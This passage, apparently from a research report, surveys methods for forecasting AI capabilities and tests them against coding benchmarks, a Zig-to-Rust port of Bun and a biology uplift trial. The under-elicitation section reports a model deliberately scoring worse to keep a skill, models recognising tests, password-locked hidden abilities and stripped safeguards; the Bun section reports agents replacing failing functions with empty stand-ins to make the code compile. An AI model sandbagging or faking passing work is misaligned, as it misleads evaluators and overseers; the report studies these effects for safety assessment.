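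For the test, they used saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, all performing at about chance level, to forecast when versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters would start to succeed. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early a forecast could still work. The last column of the table converts the lead into time, assuming as before that compute grows fourfold a year.

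| Benchmark | Compute at emergence, relative to the strongest model used | Equivalent warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

These leads are the best cases. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and on MMLU the forecasts failed when the strongest model was trained with less than about 10^22 operations. The standard for success was also generous, because by Hoffmann's formula an error of 0.1 in the loss at this scale corresponds to about a fivefold difference in compute, which is more than the longest lead in the table. Many of the forecasts were much closer than that, but a developer using the method on a new task would not know which of its own forecasts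 were.

Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta did not build a Llama 2 model of that size.

The main obstacle to using this method for weapons or attacks is the training data. The most informative runs used a few hundred examples. That many worked examples of a dangerous task may not exist, and they would be hazardous if they did. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to help less when an agent has to combine many skills. Measuring performance after fine-tuning is still worthwhile for any open-weight model, even without the extrapolation, because an attacker could fine-tune the model the same way.

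### Warning signs inside the model

A forecaster might instead look for the internal parts that an ability depends on. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, in which a model predicts what comes next in a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence in the same text and copying what followed. Researchers already knew that a simpler component, which links each token to the one just before it, forms first. Howe used the formation of this component as an alarm for induction.

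Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random seeds. The order in which the models formed the component almost perfectly matched the order in which they later acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The typical warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe then fixed his rule before testing it on new models. The forecast interval contained the actual time of acquisition for all 10 wider models and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language.

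Howe also tried to break the rule. Halving the learning rate or the batch size (settings that control how quickly and how smoothly a model learns) more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability, so a forecast of "975 steps later" would have failed. A proportional rule worked better, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step count of the alarm. Howe tested this rule on five new models at another learning rate, and all five fell within the predicted range.

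False alarms were a more serious problem. Howe built models that were blocked from acquiring induction, for example by removing repetition from their training text. He predicted that the early component would form in them anyway, but none of the ten models without repetition set off the alarm. He then designed a language in which linking each token to the previous one was useful even without induction. All ten blocked models trained on this language set off false alarms. The false alarms disappeared when he also required the model's copying to improve slightly at the same time.

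The evidence from larger models is more limited. In three families of public models with up to about a billion parameters, the component formed before the ability. But forecasts for individual runs could not be tested on the Pythia models, because their public versions were saved too far apart and all five sets acquired induction at the same saved stage.

Even if the proportional rule held for a leading model, it would give little warning. For an ability that appears on day 100 of training, the warning would come on about day 84, which is enough time to pause the run but not to design new safeguards. Developers would also need to know which component to watch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widening gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. Nobody has identified an internal precursor for planning a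 cyberattack or designing a pathogen. Developers also train one leading model at a time, without blocked copies that would show how often the warning is false.

### Rare answers among many queries

A model may be able to do something dangerous but do it so rarely that a test of a thousand queries misses it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting what will happen when users send far more queries. Developers can use the method to spot such risks before release, but only once they have trained the model.

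They start with the probability p that a given query produces the harmful answer. For a specific sentence, they can calculate p directly from the model's next-word probabilities, even if the model never writes the sentence in testing. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line:

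log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a (which is negative) and b to the ten highest scores. The riskiest of n queries should be at about the level that a share of 1/n exceed, so its score is −(log n + b)/a. In terms of the probability itself, this means

−log p = K / n^c

where K and c are positive constants that follow from a and b. The table shows an invented case in which each tenfold increase in queries reduces −log p by a third.

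| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers, and could not tell from that count alone how fast the risk was growing.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, of which 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across the wider set of tests, only 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same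 forecasts, the ones that missed were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were under two percentage points. The method was still better than fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

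Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers and checked whether they contained a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. That is plausible for ordinary users, whose past queries a company can sample, but much less plausible for an attacker who learns from each refusal. The longest forecast also covered only a thousandfold increase in queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

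### From benchmark scores to uplift

Many thresholds in biology concern uplift, how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Measuring uplift takes experiments with people, which can last months, while developers release new models much faster. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past experiments to predict the results of future ones. They define uplift U as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and suggest a regression:

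U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

The Bs are a model's benchmark scores, and the βs are weights fitted to earlier uplift studies. A developer would enter a new model's scores and run another human trial only if the predicted uplift exceeded a set limit.

Vaccaro and colleagues offer this as a first step and have not fitted it, because the data hardly exist. In their review of studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, they found missing control groups, samples that were too small, and methods too different to compare. Each study also supplies only one value of U for each model it tests. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so a regression on few studies can't identify which benchmark matters, and one more result could change the weights a lot. There is a randomized laboratory trial with novices, but a regression needs many such trials, using the same tasks with different models.

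The uplift ratio is unstable when people rarely succeed unaided. If 1 of 50 people succeeds without the model and 5 of 50 succeed with it, the uplift is 5. One more success in the unaided group would halve it. If nobody in that group had succeeded, the uplift would be infinite, and a regression couldn't use it. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite uplift as a warning sign of a new capability, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

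Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safe substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it explains more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks it was not fitted to. At that threshold, the typical prediction error is only about 13% smaller than if the forecaster had ignored the substitute and guessed the average.

### When the test understates the model

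All of these methods start from measurements of what a model can do, and those measurements tend to be too low. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) advised testing the best-performing version of a model, with improvements such as more inference compute. The importance of this advice became clearer as agents took on longer tasks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens per attempt. An evaluator with a smaller token budget would have recorded only failures, and the 3/n rule would have given a reassuringly low upper limit on the agent's success rate, even though the agent failed only because it ran out of tokens.

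A fixed budget can also distort a trend. It cuts off the longest tasks first, and new models can attempt longer tasks, so it holds them back more than old ones. METR (2026) notes that a score at one level of spending is less useful if scores keep rising as spending increases. Plotting the score against spending at least shows whether the score had levelled off.

Refusals have a similar effect. Developers of open-weight models usually test the version trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the model can undo that training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models substantially increased their measured dangerous ability, and that the difference grew with model size. A forecaster who fitted a line to results from the safety-trained versions would therefore underestimate both the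 current level of dangerous ability and how fast it increases with model size.

A model might also do worse because it recognizes the test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognizing a test lowers a model's score only if the model also has a reason to hold back. In a 2024 experiment, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet such a reason. The model read documents stating that its developers would remove its arithmetic skill if it scored highly, and its accuracy dropped from 99% to 34%.

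That experiment shows that a model can deliberately underperform when the incentive is spelled out. Nobody has measured whether or how often models do this in ordinary tests of dangerous abilities. If they do, and they get better at recognizing tests, the error would grow over time and the trend would again look too flat. Deliberate underperformance would also undermine Jones's method, which depends on the model treating test queries like real ones.

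Fine-tuning is the best available check. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task often restored the ability. For dangerous tasks, however, fine-tuning is limited by the same shortage of safe examples as Snell's method.

### Setting the alarm early

Because forecasts and tests are both imprecise, developers can leave a safety margin by setting a warning threshold below the dangerous level of capability. The threshold might be a few successes on the early milestones of an attack, or success on an easier version of the task.

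The size of the margin depends on how often the developer tests and how long it needs to respond. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. With tests at every fourfold increase, a model that just misses triggering the alarm at one test could have four times as much effective compute by the next. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year and new safeguards take six months, it will grow another 3.5-fold before they are ready. The alarm would then have to trip at about a fourteenth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. If weak elicitation delays the alarm by a further factor of two, the margin has to be 28-fold, whereas the longest lead that Snell and colleagues achieved was 4.3-fold.

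The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, commits developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The code lets each developer decide how large the margin should be.

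Developers can also add safeguards when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not established this. OpenAI used similar wording about GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier. This approach protects against a test that underestimates a model's abilities, but it starts only when the model is already close to the threshold. A wide margin gives more time but costs more. At 12-fold growth a year, a 28-fold margin means that the warning can come 16 months before the danger, and the developer has to decide whether to pay for safeguards that it may not need for more than a year.

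## Software refactoring and the gap between passing tests and usable code

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check for ordinary software work than for dangerous tasks, which nobody wants done. Developers use AI for such work every day, and much of the resulting code is public. Refactoring, a demanding example, means changing a program's structure while keeping its behaviour the same. A programmer might split a large component into smaller ones, or replace scattered copies of the same code with a single function.

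Refactoring is hard to score automatically. It can involve hundreds of files, and a change in one can break another through an undocumented dependency. Tests catch the damage only if they cover the affected behaviour. They also can't show whether the code is better structured, which is the purpose of refactoring. A model that changed nothing would pass every test of the old behaviour. People therefore have to review the result, and reviewers disagree.

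*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in a C++ project that required sending every warning through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later changed the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of each would be saved. The model's code failed a requirement that the project's maintainer had set for accepting it.

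### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

SWE-bench, the best-known software benchmark, mostly avoids these difficulties by testing smaller jobs. It gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report, then scores the model's fix with the project's own tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the benchmark's ceiling in two years.

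Some of the original SWE-bench problems had tests that rejected correct fixes, descriptions that were too vague, or tests that failed only on certain computers. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it stopped using that version too. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the human fixes during training.

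The audit covered problems that models tended to fail, so the share of faulty tests in the whole benchmark is probably well below 59.4%. But the audit found faulty tests in 82 of 138 problems, and those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

Faults on this scale can badly distort a fitted trend. Suppose the tests for 16% of the problems reject every correct solution. A model that solves 90% of the sound problems then scores 76%, and one that solves 98% scores 82%. The second model fails one-fifth as often on the sound problems, but its score is less than seven points higher. A forecaster who fits the usual S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% would detect only about a quarter of the improvement and might conclude that progress was slowing.

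Memorised fixes have the opposite effect, raising scores without any gain in skill. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out, because faulty tests matter most when models score close to the benchmark's ceiling, while the effect of memorisation depends on what each developer put in its training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a better, though still imperfect, replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% less than three months later, so even a perfect version of the benchmark would soon have stopped being useful for forecasting.

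OpenAI found similar faults in Pro and traced them to the pull requests from which both benchmarks take their problems. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase. Contributors write its tests to check their own change, not every valid way of solving the problem. The description may also leave out details that contributors and maintainers settled in discussion. A model that sees only the description can write a good solution that fails the tests because it differs from the contributor's.

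### Benchmarks that grade code like a reviewer

FrontierCode, the benchmark behind the warning example, tries to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would insist on before accepting it. Otherwise its score depends on a weighted list of qualities, such as readable code and tests that detect the original problem. A language model judges some of these qualities, which adds another possible source of error.

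When Cognition launched the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the hardest 100, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*.

That apparent rise of 20 points in four months is a poor basis for a trend. Claude Opus 5 had already scored 53.4% in July, so nearly all of the rise came in the first seven weeks. The later scores also come from a revised version of the benchmark, which gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, such as looking up a solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. A forecaster who wants a longer series would have to work out how scores on the three versions correspond.

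Lu and colleagues made their tasks difficult by demanding higher quality, not larger changes. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes longer projects, with 34 tasks from September 2026 and up to 20 hours for a model to work on each. One task is to rewrite git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig. The 20-hour limit applies to the model's running time, so unlike a METR task length, it doesn't indicate how long a person would need. Each score runs from 0 to 100%, which gives forecasters some warning of progress before any model completes a task.

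### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a review of 296 AI-written changes by four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such judgements vary. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

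Even after this adjustment, the five models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not solve the problem.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. But the tasks were small. The accepted human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and refactoring a large program creates many more opportunities to break something or ignore a convention.

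A forecast depends heavily on whether the gap stays the same size. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the sample mixed developers' flagship models with cheaper ones and stopped at Claude Sonnet 4.5, just before many users noticed what they considered a jump in quality.

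METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on passing tests but about 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions, a difference of 2.6 doublings. If that ratio stayed constant, code acceptable to maintainers would arrive nine or ten months after code that passes tests, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, or 17 months after at METR's older pace of 196 days per doubling. The data could not establish whether the ratio was constant. The horizon estimates are also rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

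More recent evidence on quality is mostly opinion. Many Anthropic employees believed Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though some disagreed. They know the code well, but they work for the company that sells the model.

### Whether developers finish sooner

AI tools can slow developers down even when the code is acceptable, if prompting, waiting and correcting take longer than writing the code by hand. METR tested this between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The best models of the time could already complete 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who treated those scores as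 a measure of usefulness would have wrongly predicted that AI would speed these developers up.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

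By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on two-thirds of tasks and 50% on the other third. If the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 20%. If developers keep every task in the second group out of the trial, it will show a saving of only 5%. For this reason, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favor a high result.

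Some developers also started an agent on one task and did something else while it ran, so they could not say how long the first task had taken. METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, as well as trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

Newer tools probably speed developers up. But the confidence intervals for the original trial and for the returning developers overlap, and the later results are biased by an unknown amount, so nobody could fit a useful trend to the data. The bias is likely to grow as the tools improve, because more developers will refuse to work without them.

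### More code, but fewer extra releases

Studies that use records of developers' output avoid the problem of asking people to work without AI, and they show larger effects. A 2026 study by He and colleagues found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

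Some of the extra activity may produce code of little value. The gap may also exist because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose coding takes 36% of the total time and becomes 2.8 times faster, while design, review and testing take as long as before. Each release then takes 77% of the old time, so developers can make 30% more of them. Even if coding took no time, releases could rise by only 56%. Under these assumptions, a forecaster who extrapolated from coding activity would overestimate releases by more with each new model, unless AI also sped up the rest of the work.

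Epoch AI tried to measure the size of the work instead of counting changes. It took 7,524 pull requests accepted into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026 and had three leading AI models estimate how long each would take an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. If the estimates are right, such days would be impossible without tools that speed people up. However, the models estimated the time needed to reproduce the final code, not its value, and Codex is a coding agent whose developers have strong reasons to use AI heavily.

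### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, a single engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate Bun into Rust in 11 days. Bun, which Sumner created, is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript software, and it had more than half a million lines of code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in detail. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. His account is therefore also an advertisement for his employer's product, though it is unusually open about what went wrong.

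Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, which had led to a long series of crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such problems. Sumner wanted to move the program to Rust without changing its behaviour or architecture, which makes the project similar to refactoring.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other agents traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. He ran about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once. Typically one agent wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the change, not the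 reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it worked at first. Sumner reports about 16,000 compiler errors (The Pragmatic Engineer gives 1,600, probably by mistake). The agents fixed those, then worked through the failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and by 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

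Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code. He estimates that the work would have taken a year for three engineers who knew the code, and says that Bun would never have attempted it.

The agents needed close supervision. Early on, several ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. When Sumner told them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Tests filled the disk and crashed the machine several times. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and rewriting the agents' instructions, and he seldom corrected code by hand. Having one expert supervise 64 agents saved a lot of labour, but the system could not restructure a large codebase unaided.

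Bun also had advantages that most refactorings lack. The old program defined the correct behaviour in every detail, so the agents had few design decisions to make. Its tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux, were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked unchanged on the new version. Sumner also kept the old structure and postponed the most open-ended part of the job, which was reshaping the code into the style Rust programmers prefer. About 4% of the new code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", which allow operations that Rust's compiler can't check.

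Even this many checks missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, most of them from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the code that added a file to a list was inside a check that a condition was true. Zig runs such code in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent removes it from the version that users receive, so the feature broke only for users.

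The new version has these regressions, but Sumner also counts 128 old bugs that it fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the new version since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program. Wide use without obvious trouble is good evidence that the port works, but weaker evidence about how easily people will be able to maintain the code in a few years.

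### Could a trend have dated the port?

Neither SWE-bench scores nor METR's time horizons had provided a forecast date for a port like this. A naive extrapolation of METR's trend would have predicted it far too late. Three engineers working for a year is about 6,000 hours of work. If the 50% horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 6,000 hours in November 2028, two and a half years after Sumner finished.

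However, METR would not count the port as a single 6,000-hour task, because it divides so easily into smaller ones. Spread over 1,448 files, Sumner's estimate comes to about four hours per file. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. Even if the port would have taken a person twice Sumner's estimate, the average file would have taken about eight hours, which is still within that horizon.

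The files also did not have to be right the first time. With an 80% success rate per file, about 290 would have been wrong, and the compiler and tests would have exposed most of those. Dividing the task by file leaves out the work of making the files fit together, which took most of the 11 days, but the compiler and tests guided that work too.

A forecaster who knew in early 2026 that the job would split into file-sized pieces and that an enormous test suite existed might well have predicted that the port was possible. The same forecaster would have had to be much more cautious about a refactoring with few tests, where mistakes could go unnoticed, or one that required a new architecture, where there would be no old design to settle disagreements. The forecaster could not have used the model's benchmark scores and time horizon to tell these cases apart, because the model would be the same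 in all of them.

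## Biology research and the gap between written answers and laboratory results

The agents that translated Bun could find most of their mistakes quickly, because a compiler and a huge test suite covered the whole program. Biology has no comparable checks, so a novice who contaminates a dish of cells may not notice for days and may never find out which step went wrong.

Forecasts about AI in biology often fail to distinguish between answering experts' written questions, helping a novice do laboratory work, and discovering something new. By early 2025, models had overtaken experts on difficult written questions. That summer, however, the largest laboratory trial with novices found no increase in the share who finished the main sequence of tasks. AI agents have also begun to produce discoveries, though most public information about these discoveries comes from the companies that sell the models.

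### Written tests and a forecast that was years late

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems such as why an experiment failed. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities, with web search, scored 22% on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, better than 94% of them.

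The strict marking exaggerates the difference in knowledge. If each question has five statements and errors are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly gets 22% of the questions right, and someone who judges 85% correctly gets 44%.

Newer models have also done well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a model called Beam among the best on the VCT, using only the questions without images. These make up 107 of the 279 questions in the version it used, and experts scored 21.1% on them. Results on this subset may not carry over to the full test, since lab work often requires judging what a sample looks like. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material and, according to the report, measures knowledge relevant to misuse rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

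LAB-Bench, from 2024, is broader, with more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as reading figures, correcting protocols and working with DNA sequences. In a 2025 comparison of models released since late 2022, Justen found that several matched or beat experts on the LAB-Bench questions about molecular cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA. The best score on the VCT's text questions rose more than fourfold over the same period.

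In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records when a model would match a top team of virologists on the VCT. Most of the specialists expected this after 2030, but when the institute had models tested, o3 had already done it.

This error came from expert judgement. Extrapolating the rising VCT scores would probably have given a much earlier date. But neither method would have shown how much the models could help someone in a laboratory, which the experts overestimated.

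### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

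The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

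Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The table compares these results with the rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial and with forecasts from experts and superforecasters.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and superforecasters' forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
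| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much the models would help. They expected the models to more than double the success rate.

Because so few people finished, the trial had much less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the completion rate or more than doubled it.

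The trial is more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning uplift studies around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. A fivefold increase here would have meant about 25 people finishing in the AI group instead of 4, which the trial would almost certainly have detected.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so its results deserve less confidence than those of an analysis chosen in advance.

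The models did seem to help people get started and make progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (80% compared with 63%), but this was one of several comparisons. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into a finished result.

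The AI group did worse on only one step, finishing the molecular cloning task. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Justen had found that models performed at expert level on molecular cloning in LAB-Bench.

Hong and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks overstate the help a novice will get because experts write the questions. An expert's question contains the relevant details in the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong answer until an experiment fails.

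Another possibility is that the participants used the models badly. They had only four hours of training with them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. During the trial, people with AI models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

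Hong and colleagues say their results don't give a worst case for biological risk. People with newer models, or more skill at using them, could achieve more. On the other hand, the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, helped fund the work. It was consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over the trial. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

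### Why steadily rising scores need not bring steady uplift

Laboratory work has several obstacles, and improvements in a model's written answers may remove only some of them. Suppose a novice has to get past four, with a 50% chance at each. The novice's success rate is then about 6%, close to that of the internet group. If a model's advice removes one obstacle, the rate doubles to 12.5%, and removing a second raises it to 25%.

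If the other two obstacles depend on manual skill that written advice barely improves, the success rate stays at 25% however high the model's VCT score climbs. It could then rise suddenly because of other tools, whose effects no written test measures. Hong and colleagues mention augmented reality that could guide people's hands as they work, and tools that automate laboratory procedures. If these removed the last two obstacles, the success rate would quadruple with no change in the model's knowledge of virology.

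Tracking uplift directly through trials would take a lot of laboratory time. Participants in this trial spent a total of nearly 23,000 hours there. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. At the same attendance, that would take more than 100,000 hours. Easier tasks would need fewer people because more participants would succeed, but those tasks would be less like the work that worries people.

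A single trial provides only one point on a curve. A second trial with newer models would add another, but if its estimate were as uncertain as the 1.42 from this trial, it would have to be about 3.5 for the difference to be statistically significant. Uplift could double between model generations without the two trials detecting it.

The models also change while a trial is running and before its results are published. Participants got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks of the experiment left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left, so Hong and colleagues measured the effect of a changing mixture of models. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session. At the ECI's pace of 14 points a year, the leading models would have improved by about seven points by then.

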